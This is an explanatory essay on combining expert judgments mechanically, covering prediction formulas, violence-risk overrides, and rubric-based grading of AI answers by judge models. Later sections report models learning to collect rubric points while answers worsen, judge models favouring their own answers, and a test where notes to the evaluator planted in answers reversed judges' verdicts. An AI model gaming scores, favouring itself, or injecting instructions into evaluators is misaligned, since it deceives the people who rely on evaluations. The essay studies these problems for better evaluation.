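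Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four rows. The exception, telling neurosis from psychosis, had by far the most data, with 861 patients and 11 test scores. The grade predictions had only 90 students and 10 variables. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per variable before trusting fitted weights, and an evaluator with only a few dozen labelled answers would often have fewer. The 0.19 for faculty ratings is unreliable because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

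In Grove and Meehl's meta-analysis, weights fitted by methods such as regression did best, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. This hardly contradicts Dawes, because he considers it nonsensical to add raw scores measured on different scales.

Critics of Dawes objected that correlations don't reflect how serious each kind of error is. He replied that a university with a fixed number of places only has to rank its applicants. But an AI judge that flags unsafe answers has to decide about each answer separately, so it would first have to turn the summed score into a calibrated probability.

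### Three changes at once

Replacing an expert's verdict with a computed estimate can change three things: the answer becomes a number instead of a category, a fixed rule replaces the expert's overall impression, and the rule's weights may come from past outcomes. Most of the studies changed more than one of these.

| Comparison | Expert's answer | Rule's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
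| Burgess, parole | Forecast, or undecided | Count of factors | Number, fixed rule |
| Dawes, judges and formulas imitating them | Number | Number | Fixed rule |
| Kuncel and colleagues, eight samples with equal weights | Rating | Sum or average | Fixed rule |
| Einhorn, biopsies | Severity rating | Regression estimate | Fixed rule, fitted weights |

In Einhorn's 1972 study, which Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was usually fatal at the time. They coded several features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the doctors' coded features did predict survival. The doctors had recorded useful information but didn't combine it well. Their severity ratings were already numbers, so asking for a number did not solve the problem.

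The eight equal-weight samples are the cleanest test in Kuncel and colleagues' data, because the weights in their rules were not fitted. The rule beat the experts in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17. Across all 25 samples, the experts did better only once, when faculty members predicted the success of 38 students.

These studies support using a fixed rule much more directly than they support asking for a number. The better evidence for asking for numbers is the statistical work on what researchers lose when they split a measurement into categories.

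A fixed rule also lets different people supply the facts and the priorities. In 1974, Denver's police wanted to replace their standard bullet with one more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents said the new bullet would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that did better than the standard one on all three, and the city adopted it.

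### Violence risk: summed scores and final ratings

Mental health professionals who assess a person's risk of violence often produce both a total score and an overall judgment. In a method called structured professional judgment, the assessor scores a list of risk factors, such as past violence, and then rates the person as low, moderate or high risk. The rating can reflect individual circumstances and doesn't have to follow from the total. The best-known tool of this kind is the HCR-20.

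Comparing an assessor's summed scores with their final rating is the closest available test of an estimate against a verdict, because the same person gives both after studying the same case. *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* (Chevalier, 2017), a doctoral dissertation, combined 69 samples totalling 10,871 people. Final ratings predicted later behaviour with an average AUROC of 0.701, and summed scores with 0.698. The two differed significantly in only eight samples.

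The tie is a good result for the assessors, because a three-level rating starts at a disadvantage. Cutting a normally distributed score with an AUROC of 0.70 into three equal-sized groups lowers the AUROC to about 0.67. The assessors seem to have made up the difference with information that the total left out. Chevalier found more direct evidence of this when she used both measures together. Among people with the same total, those with a higher rating had about twice the odds of reoffending (odds ratio 1.96).

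Results vary a lot between studies. One HCR-20 study that Chevalier cites found an AUROC of 0.86 for the rating and 0.59 for the total. A meta-analysis of tools for sexual violence found the opposite, with a standardised effect of 0.66 for the total and 0.46 for the rating. Researchers who test whether the rating adds anything may also be more likely to publish when they find that it does, so Chevalier asked them for unpublished results.

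*The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a review, found that 176 of 191 studies of the tool's second version relied on summed item scores, although the tool's developers intended assessors to use the final rating. One study that also tested the final ratings, *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, followed 100 patients released after courts found them not guilty because of a mental disorder. The final ratings improved on predictions from the summed scores.

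Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) combined 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments and found that summed scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment, in which professionals used no tool. Chevalier's assessors, by contrast, scored every item just before giving their rating. Much of the benefit may therefore come from scoring the items first, and less from adding up the scores. No study here tests this directly, which would require randomly assigning assessors to give a rating either with or without scoring the items first.

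The comparison also can't separate the effect of a number from the effect of a fixed rule, since the sum is a number produced by a fixed rule, while the rating is a category chosen by judgment. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking assessors for a percentage as well as a category, or by using fixed cut-offs to turn the sum into a rating of low, moderate or high.

### When assessors override the score

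Some tools start from a computed risk level and let the assessor override it. *Betting Against the Odds* explains that researchers who favoured formulas but also valued clinical judgment proposed this as a middle ground. This design provides a cleaner test of judgment, because the risk levels before and after the override are both categories.

In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) analysed the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors changed the inventory's risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those changes raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

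Overrides didn't help in studies from other settings either. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* reports that risk levels predicted young people's reoffending both before and after overrides, but the original levels predicted it better. *Risk Assessment Overrides* covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States, and its subtitle describes overrides as "shuffling the risk deck" without improving prediction.

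The Ontario assessors may not have been trying to improve the prediction. An assessor who worries more about being blamed for a missed case than about excessive supervision has a reason to raise the level even if the estimate is right. An agency that shares this concern can lower the threshold for everyone, which preserves the ranking, whereas individual overrides raise the level for some people but not for others with the same risk. Orton and colleagues also found that override use varied with gender, race and type of offence.

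Overriding a score reduces accuracy, while final ratings made after scoring the items are as accurate as the sum of the items. This difference is puzzling because the two tasks are similar. One possible reason is that the items on many structured tools have no fitted weights, which leaves the assessor more room to improve on the total. The tools also differ in the people they cover and in how assessors learn to use them.

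### Delaying the overall judgment

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls working as a psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Army interviewers talked to each recruit and formed a general impression of how well he would do. These impressions were nearly useless. Kahneman chose six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and told the interviewers to ask factual questions about one trait and score it from 1 to 5 before moving to the next. A formula then combined the scores.

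The interviewers complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he asked them to close their eyes after scoring the traits, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give an overall score. The sum of the six trait scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the overall score predicted it as well as the sum did, and he gave the two equal weight.

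Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony later adapted this approach for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Under their mediating assessments protocol, a company considering an acquisition lists the few factors that matter most, such as the quality of the target's management and the likely savings. Analysts assess each factor separately, using facts and preferably a rating against comparable cases. Decision-makers review all the assessments before discussing whether to go ahead, and can still use their intuition at that point.

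The delay is meant to limit the halo effect, in which an early impression influences later ones. For example, someone who likes the chief executive may be too optimistic about the savings. Separate assessments keep these errors independent, so they are more likely to cancel out. The evidence for the protocol comes mainly from research on structured interviews, not from trials of the whole procedure, but the findings on violence risk are consistent with it. An overall judgment seems to do little harm if the judge makes it after scoring the parts.

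### Rare facts, selected studies and old formulas

Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that should overrule a formula. An equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast, so nobody should trust the equation. Defenders of clinical judgment argue that experts often notice such facts.

Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician who overrules a formula has to be right in more than half of the disagreements to beat it. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 700 right, and a clinician overrules it in 100 of them. In each of those 100, one of them must be right and the other wrong. If the clinician is right in 40, the formula is right in the other 60, and the clinician finishes with 680 correct predictions. The studies show that clinicians rarely get more than half of the disagreements right.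 A broken leg is also unusually clear evidence, because anyone can see the cast and knows what it prevents. The reasons for overruling a forecast of someone's behaviour are rarely that clear.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument. Many disagreements between clinicians and the formula come from inconsistent weighting, not from a special fact, and these could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians should overrule the formula only when the evidence is very clear, but they knew of no study that had tested this. Assessors who override 15% of scores are clearly not limiting themselves to such exceptional cases.

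Critics also objected that researchers chose comparisons that favoured the formula. Dawes answers that the critics had 25 years to produce better experts or tasks and failed. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, only 5 of 29 clinicians beat equal weights and none beat the fitted formula. But later comparisons in medicine have been closer. In a review of 41 studies that compared prognostic models with clinicians, the median AUROC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, though 39 of the studies had a high risk of bias. A review of diagnostic rules concluded that they are rarely better than clinicians, and that most differences probably arise because the rules and clinicians use different thresholds.

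Formulas can also become outdated when jobs or patients change. Kuncel and colleagues point out that the main parts of jobs such as management have been stable for decades, and that a weighted sum can still work with the wrong weights unless an item's effect reverses. If circumstances change, experts can choose new weights and still use the formula to combine the items. Grove and Meehl note that a clinic can check a borrowed formula by recording its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. These points support a formula's rankings more than its probabilities, which still need recalibrating if reoffending becomes more or less common.

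### A language model extracts the facts and code computes the score

Formulas once required a person to read the case file and code each item. Language models can now do this, and a program can then combine the coded items.

Language models can also help write the formula. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system in which a language model proposes yes-or-no rules and a program tests them on patient data. The program keeps a few rules, each worth one point. The model plays no part in scoring individual patients. On eight prediction tasks, the resulting checklists did better than scores built by earlier methods, and their AUROC was similar to that of more flexible models. On two further tasks, they ranked patients better than established guideline scores.

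A checklist that gives one point per rule can still give some facts more weight than others, if several rules use the same fact. One of the checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis and counts two or more points as high risk. It gives one point if a measure of lung function is at most 50% of the expected value, and another if it is at most 30%. A patient at 28% therefore gets two points and counts as high risk from that measurement alone.

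A doctor's note may also leave out facts the formula needs. *MedCalc-Bench*, the standard test of language models on medical scores, treats an input that the note doesn't mention as absent or normal. A patient whose blood test is missing gets no points for it, so any error this causes makes the score too low.

Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested an alternative in *Unknown is not normal*. A language model labels each input as present, absent or unknown, and has to quote the supporting part of the note. If the quote isn't in the note word for word, the code changes the label to unknown. The code then calculates the lowest and highest scores that are still possible, and asks the clinician a question only if the answer could change the decision.

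The HEART score for chest pain, for example, treats 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. Suppose a patient has 2 points so far and the note doesn't give the troponin result, which can add up to 2 more. The total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the program prompts for the result. If the patient had 0 points, the total could not exceed 2, and the program would report low risk without it.

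Vera Zúñiga compared this method with three others on 1,200 invented emergency cases and six medical scores, using a simulated clinician to answer questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, extracted the facts for all the methods except the agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5 for the whole task.

| Method | Correct risk category | Questions per case | Patients placed in too low a category |
|---|---|---|---|
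| Ask about every missing fact | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the answer could matter | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing facts as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| Agent handles the whole task | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

A fixed rule applies its assumptions consistently, even when they are wrong. Treating missing facts as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a category, even though the extraction was nearly perfect.

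The agent did as well as the program when the clinician gave perfect answers, but 9.5% of the agent's questions could not have changed the result. When the clinician sometimes gave wrong or vague answers, or none, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, against 87.0% for the program. On messy notes, the agent scored 99.8% and the program 98.6%, because the program's small model made more extraction errors. There are reasons to compute the score in code even when the agent is accurate. The program never answers before the facts determine the category, its calculation can be checked line by line, and it works with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

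When nobody can supply a missing fact, the program has to decline to answer or make an assumption. In one analysis, Vera Zúñiga had it choose the highest risk category still possible. With the unreliable clinician, this put 10–13% of patients in too high a category. An emergency department may prefer that to missed cases, but this assumption, like treating missing facts as normal, involves a choice about which errors are worse.

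In this experiment, the program was "correct" if it reached the category the score would give with complete information, whether or not that category predicted what happened to the patient. A model from the same family as the extractor wrote the invented notes, which were cleaner than real ones. Of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to settle the category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating missing facts as normal gave the right category in 69% of these reports, and in 22% for HEART.

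## Grading AI answers item by item

Rubric grading applies mechanical combination to AI answers, but the verdicts come before the estimate, rather than after it as usual. The judge model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of many narrow criteria, such as whether an answer tells the patient to see a doctor, and a fixed rule adds up the verdicts to produce a score. Any final decision, such as whether to release a model, depends on that score.

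### How HealthBench computes a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models reply in 5,000 conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, explains the scoring. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer contains, and negative points if it describes a mistake. The judge model reads the conversation with one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is

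(points for all the criteria met) / (positive points available)

Suppose the positive criteria are worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and an answer meets the first two but loses 4 points for a mistake. Its score is (7 + 5 − 4)/15 = 8/15, or 53%. The denominator includes only the positive criteria, so a faultless answer scores 100%. An answer scores below zero if its penalties exceed the points it earns.

Under this rule, good content can make up for a dangerous mistake. In the guide's example, a woman is afraid of starting insulin. The four positive criteria are worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points, and inventing clinical information subtracts 8. An answer that meets all four criteria but invents a fact scores 14/22 (64%), which is higher than the 12/22 (55%) for an answer that meets only the first two and invents nothing.

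Other benchmarks give no partial credit. PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on 100 tasks in electronic health records, passes a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks, reports that ten leading models together failed only 912 of 6,700 checkpoints (14%) but completed just half of the tasks. Averaging the same checkpoint verdicts would give a score of 86%.

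### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians' on 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 responses.

The measure of agreement was macro F1. The F1 for "met" is high only if physicians agree with most of the judge's "met" verdicts and the judge finds most of the criteria that physicians marked "met". Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that physicians disagreed with each other in about 22.5% of cases, which limits how well any judge can do. Physicians' macro F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. The Decoder reported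 at the launch that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

The check leaves out most of the criteria. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation. Judges can differ a lot on these. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded the open model gpt-oss-120b with Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1. On the full benchmark, the model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, it scored 11.6 points higher. On the version that uses only the consensus criteria, it scored 6.4 points lower, so a judge can look strict on the criteria that physicians checked and still be lenient on the rest.

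### Scores in late 2026

The leading models now get similar scores on HealthBench. *InclusionMed* ran it on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, and dropped it because the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes HealthBench as approaching a "noise ceiling". It recommends a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions.

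The table gives OpenAI's results for its own models. The adjusted scores allow for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points to shorter answers at the same rate.

| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length (characters) | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
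|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

The five models are within 2.5 points of each other on HealthBench after the adjustment, and 12.9 points apart on the Professional version. Without the adjustment, Astra would be third on HealthBench, behind two weaker models that write longer answers.

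OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives adjusted Professional scores for other companies' models, including 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

On the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 13%. Brevity may partly explain the low score. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers had 200 to 500.

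### How closely judges agree on narrow criteria

*SLR-Eval* (2026) measured agreement with current judges. Its 58 tasks come from design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. An AI agent reads a proposal and must find its flaws and suggest changes. The 1,726 criteria come from reviews of the same proposals by the projects' own experts.

With 23 agents, this gave 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every pair three times. Two verdicts on the same pair agreed 94.08% of the time on average, and all nine verdicts agreed on 85.79% of the pairs.

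Some of this agreement is to be expected, because a quarter of the comparisons are between two verdicts from the same judge. The agents also failed most of the criteria, so judges who usually guessed "not met" would often agree. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.836. Together, the raw agreement rate and kappa imply that chance alone would produce about 64% agreement.

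Two human reviewers independently graded 852 of the pairs and agreed on 89.6%. A single verdict from a judge model agreed with one reviewer 91.3% of the time and with the other 88.5%, an average of 89.9%. Using the majority of the nine verdicts raised agreement with each reviewer by about one percentage point, to 92.4% and 89.7%.

Breaking a judgment into narrow items doesn't guarantee agreement at this level. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the criteria. It is probably easier to tell whether a response mentions a particular software flaw than whether medical advice is suitable.

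### Checklists compared with a single choice

Subramanian tested whether a checklist makes an AI judge more accurate. Fourteen typed decision models chose the best of two or four answers, both by making a single overall choice and by scoring each answer separately with a checklist. The checklist had six general questions, such as whether the answer was complete, and three to six questions that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for the prompt. Each answer's score was the average log-odds of "yes" across the questions, so it used probabilities instead of verdicts.

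The table shows the percentage of correct choices for six of the models. LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers the answer that follows the instructions, and RewardBench 2 tests whether it picks the best of four answers.

| Model | LLMBar, single choice | LLMBar, checklist | RewardBench 2, single choice | RewardBench 2, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 88.3 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 84.7 |
| d1-ultra | 87.6 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
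| Jev 1.14 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Clef | 64.0 | 81.1 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 75.2 | 85.0 | 64.3 | 77.3 |
| Kev-4B | 71.8 | 81.1 | 57.3 | 71.0 |

Checklists mainly helped the weaker models. For the five strongest, they gave a significant gain only once, for pplx-decider on a third test.

Some of the gain from using a checklist may come from scoring each answer separately instead of comparing the two. Some weak models are bad at comparing. Kev-4B changed 38.6% of its verdicts on JudgeBench when the two answers swapped places, while the strongest models changed 8–13%. Having models give each answer one overall rating, without a checklist, would show how much of the gain comes from scoring the answers separately.

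Checklists also can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers, checklists didn't significantly help any of the 14 models. But when GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each question, 11 of them reached 90–93%.

### Choosing the criteria and the points

A rubric reflects its writer's preferences. On HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, so adding material to an answer is a good way to gain points. In *SLR-Eval*, an answer gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts missed, because no criterion mentions it. Language models drafted those criteria from the experts' discussions, and human reviewers changed or removed 24% of them.

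The score also depends on how many points each criterion is worth. The answer that scored 8/15 would get only 1/3 if every criterion and penalty counted as one point. Research on prediction found that equal weights often work about as well as fitted ones, but those researchers could test the weights against outcomes. Rubric writers usually have no outcome that would show whether a safety warning should be worth 7 points or 3, so the points reflect their priorities, as does a decision about how much worse one kind of error is than another.

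The scale can also make scores hard to interpret. *WHBench* has 23 criteria, and an answer's raw total can range from −58 to +92. The benchmark converts this to a percentage by adding 58 and dividing by 150, so an answer whose points and penalties cancel out gets 39%, whereas it would get zero on HealthBench.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge can favour its own answers even when a criterion has an objectively correct verdict. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judge models on two benchmarks whose criteria a program can check. One tests whether answers follow instructions such as "no commas", and the other tests whether code passes particular unit tests.

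The researchers measured how often the judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. For example, if a judge wrongly passes 15% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 10% of those in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5.

On the code tests, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts there, so its ratio is based on a small number of errors. Better programmers also make mistakes that are harder to spot, but GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups when the researchers compared only answers of similar difficulty. The evidence was weaker for simple instructions, where only two judges had a significant preference for their own answers.

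HealthBench's criteria have no objectively correct verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. The two Llama judges didn't favour their own answers. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe mistakes and on subjects such as communication and emergency referrals.

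A bias of 4 points is large enough to affect rankings. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 3.8 points on HealthBench Professional, and the judge, GPT-5.4, is also an OpenAI model. Nobody in these studies measured GPT-5.4's self-preference, so we don't know whether it explains the lead. A simple check would be to have a judge from another company grade the same answers.

Item-by-item grading still showed much less self-preference than choosing between two answers, and about as much as giving an overall score. A majority vote among judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it. Dropping the criteria judges disagreed on also reduced it, though this may remove the criteria that require the most judgment.

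### One impression behind many verdicts

With 12 equally weighted criteria and independent errors, the error in the average score is about 3.5 times smaller than the error on a single criterion. But a judge who likes an answer may pass every doubtful item, which is a halo effect. If this gives the errors a correlation of 0.3, the error in the average is only 1.7 times smaller.

The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* may show this effect. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. If each answer had 12 equally weighted criteria and the physicians' disagreements on them were independent, the average difference would be about 0.11. Unequal points and penalties probably explain some of the excess, but one physician may also have been more lenient than the other throughout an answer.

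Sending each criterion to the judge separately, as HealthBench does, may not solve the problem, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time and can form the same impression. Pombal and colleagues compared separate requests with a single request listing all the criteria, and found slightly more self-preference with separate requests. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for the judge to excuse a failure. The experiment measured only self-preference, so the result may not hold for other shared impressions, such as a liking for confident writing.

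### Models that learn to collect points

When developers train models directly on rubric scores, the scores may rise faster than the quality of the answers. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model built on Kimi-K2.6. The base model lost points mostly by leaving out things the criteria required, so the developers trained it to include them. Its score rose from 50.3 to 60.1 on HealthBench Professional and from 22.2 to 33.2 on HealthBench Hard. But the answers that got worse lost an average of 25 points on Professional and 51 on Hard, so the developers reversed this round of training.

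Some answers will always score lower by chance after retraining, so picking out those answers exaggerates the damage. Still, a fall of 51 points is large, and the rising average would have hidden it. The developers tried again with cleaner examples, less boilerplate and shorter training, and the scores reached 63.4 and 37.2. Physicians would have to compare the answers without the rubric to determine how much of this gain is better medical advice and how much is a better match with the criteria, because the totals don't separate the two.

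Penalties can discourage models from guessing to gain points. *SLR-Eval* subtracts points when an agent contradicts something the experts agreed on, which lowered Grok 4.6's score at high effort from 0.304 to 0.223. OpenAI's length adjustment has a similar purpose, but it also penalises a long answer whose extra material is useful.

An answer can also contain text meant to influence the evaluator. Subramanian tested this by adding a note to the evaluator in the worse of two answers. When models made a single overall choice, the note reversed 17–49% of correct verdicts for nine typed models and less than 5% for the other five. Checklists reduced this effect for eight of the nine vulnerable models.

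### Overall scores, graded items and yes/no items

An overall score takes the fewest requests, one instead of a dozen. It works well when a strong judge only needs to pick the better answer. The strongest models Subramanian tested gained little from checklists. An overall score also works well for qualities that people recognise but can't easily list, such as whether a story is moving.

Yes/no items are better when developers need to know what to fix. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met almost the same share of the criteria for completeness, weighted by points (73.9% and 74.1%). On medical safety, Astra met 81.7% and DeepSeek 59.4%. An overall score would not show where the models differ. Yes/no items work best for facts that a reviewer can check in the text, and they have the clear definitions that make pass/fail labels popular. If one mistake should rule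 out an answer however good the rest is, the verdict on that mistake should be kept separate from the total.

Graded items suit qualities that come in degrees, such as how clearly an answer explains a risk. They keep information that a yes/no verdict would discard, but judges agree on them less often. In *SLR-Eval*, agreement between verdicts fell from 94.08% to 92.28% when judges also had to separate responses that contradicted a criterion from those that merely failed to meet it. The drop is small, and the benchmark needs this distinction to penalise guessing.

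Another option is to keep the yes/no questions but ask the judge for the probability of a "yes" to each. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of meeting the 7-point criterion, 60% for the 5-point one and 40% for the 3-point one, and a 55% chance of containing a mistake that loses 4 points. Counting everything above 50% as a "yes" gives 8/15, or 53%. Weighting the points by their probabilities gives 8.3/15, or 55%. If the chance of the mistake falls to 45%, the first score rises to 80% and the second to 58%. The second method is less sensitive to borderline verdicts, but its accuracy depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are.

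## Setting the threshold and computing the decision

To turn a probability or a total score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, the value at which the decision changes. They can calculate it from how bad each kind of error is, fit it to cases that people have already reviewed, or derive it from a limit on how many errors they will accept.

### Starting from costs

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer helped bring the first method into medicine. Their 1980 paper on the threshold approach sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor does nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and orders a test if it is in between. An AI judge can work the same way, with human review in place of the test.

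The threshold follows from how much worse one error is than the other, but people find that ratio hard to state. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest a more concrete way to express it. Their imaginary doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. The doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The owner of a chatbot could ask how many flagged answers a reviewer should be willing to read to find one that is unsafe.

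The ratio also depends on how well the action works. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If 10% of patients would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents one attack per 100 patients and causes one side effect, so 10% is the break-even point. If it cut the risk by a fifth instead, it would break even at 5%. Similarly, if users can easily get around a block, blocking prevents less harm and the threshold should be higher.

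A threshold calculated from the relative losses from wrong actions and human reviews needs no past cases, but it does need calibrated estimates. Brom and Weigang tested this on typed decision models that sorted users' requests. A program acted on confident answers and sent the rest to a person. If a wrong action is as bad as ten reviews, the program should act alone only when confidence is above 90%. For Jev, which was well calibrated, this rule produced an average loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to 1,000 labelled requests. For an overconfident version of Laya, an open model, the loss was 0.99, and recalibrating the model reduced it to 0.79. When a wrong action was as bad as 100 reviews, recalibration reduced the loss more, from 3.04 to 1.28.

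### Starting from reviewed cases

Someone with enough reviewed cases can try every possible threshold on them and keep the one with the lowest total loss. This uses only the order of the estimates, so it works even if they are badly calibrated. But if one kind of error is far worse than the other, the chosen threshold depends on a few rare mistakes. When a wrong action counted as 100 times the loss of a review, the threshold that Brom and Weigang fitted for a retrained version of Laya had an average loss of 0.90 reviews per request on new data. The threshold calculated directly from the relative losses had an average loss of 0.59.

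The reviewed cases also have to include answers that the judge passed. A team that reviews only flagged answers can't count its missed cases.

### Starting from a permitted error rate

Many organisations would rather set a limit, for example that at most 5% of the messages they let through may be harmful. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compared three ways of finding a threshold that respects such a limit. It tested nine models on six datasets, which covered harmful messages, attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions, unsafe behaviour by AI agents, and irrelevant documents. The system had to allow or block each item without asking a human. The limit applied to the share of allowed items that were harmful or, for documents, the share of discarded documents that were relevant. With limits from 5% to 50%, this gave 282 settings.

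| How the threshold was chosen | Settings with a measurable error rate | Limit exceeded | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the limit | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.1 points |
| Fitted to reviewed cases | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.2 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.1 points |

The first method sets the threshold equal to the limit, so a limit of 15% means allowing everything with an estimate below 15%. With calibrated estimates this is safe but too strict, because most of the allowed items have a risk well below 15%. On one set of messages, Jev allowed only 69% of the harmless ones with this method, when a looser threshold could have allowed 97% and still met the limit. With bad estimates, the share of allowed items that are harmful can far exceed the limit. At the same limit, 61% of the messages that a model called Span-01 allowed on another dataset were harmful.

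The second method picks the threshold that lets through as many harmless items as possible while keeping the error rate on the reviewed cases within the limit. That error rate usually ends up right at the limit, so the rate on new cases is about as likely to be above the limit as below it, though the excess is usually small.

Learn Then Test leaves a margin for chance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed it for any model whose output depends on an adjustable setting. For a threshold, it works like this:

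1. Choose the limit and an acceptable chance of breaking it, which was 10% in Messoudi and Mansar's study. Without looking at the reviewed cases, list some candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. For the strictest threshold, count how many reviewed items it would allow and how many of those are harmful.
3. Calculate how likely it would be to find so few harmful items if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
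4. If that probability is 10% or less, accept the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise, stop.
5. Use the loosest threshold accepted. If there is none, block everything.

Suppose the limit is 10%, and the reviewed cases give these results.

| Flag at or above | Items allowed | Harmful among them | Chance of so few if the true rate were 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1 (2%) | 3.4% | Accept |
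| 10% | 100 | 5 (5%) | 5.8% | Accept |
| 15% | 150 | 12 (8%) | 25% | Stop |

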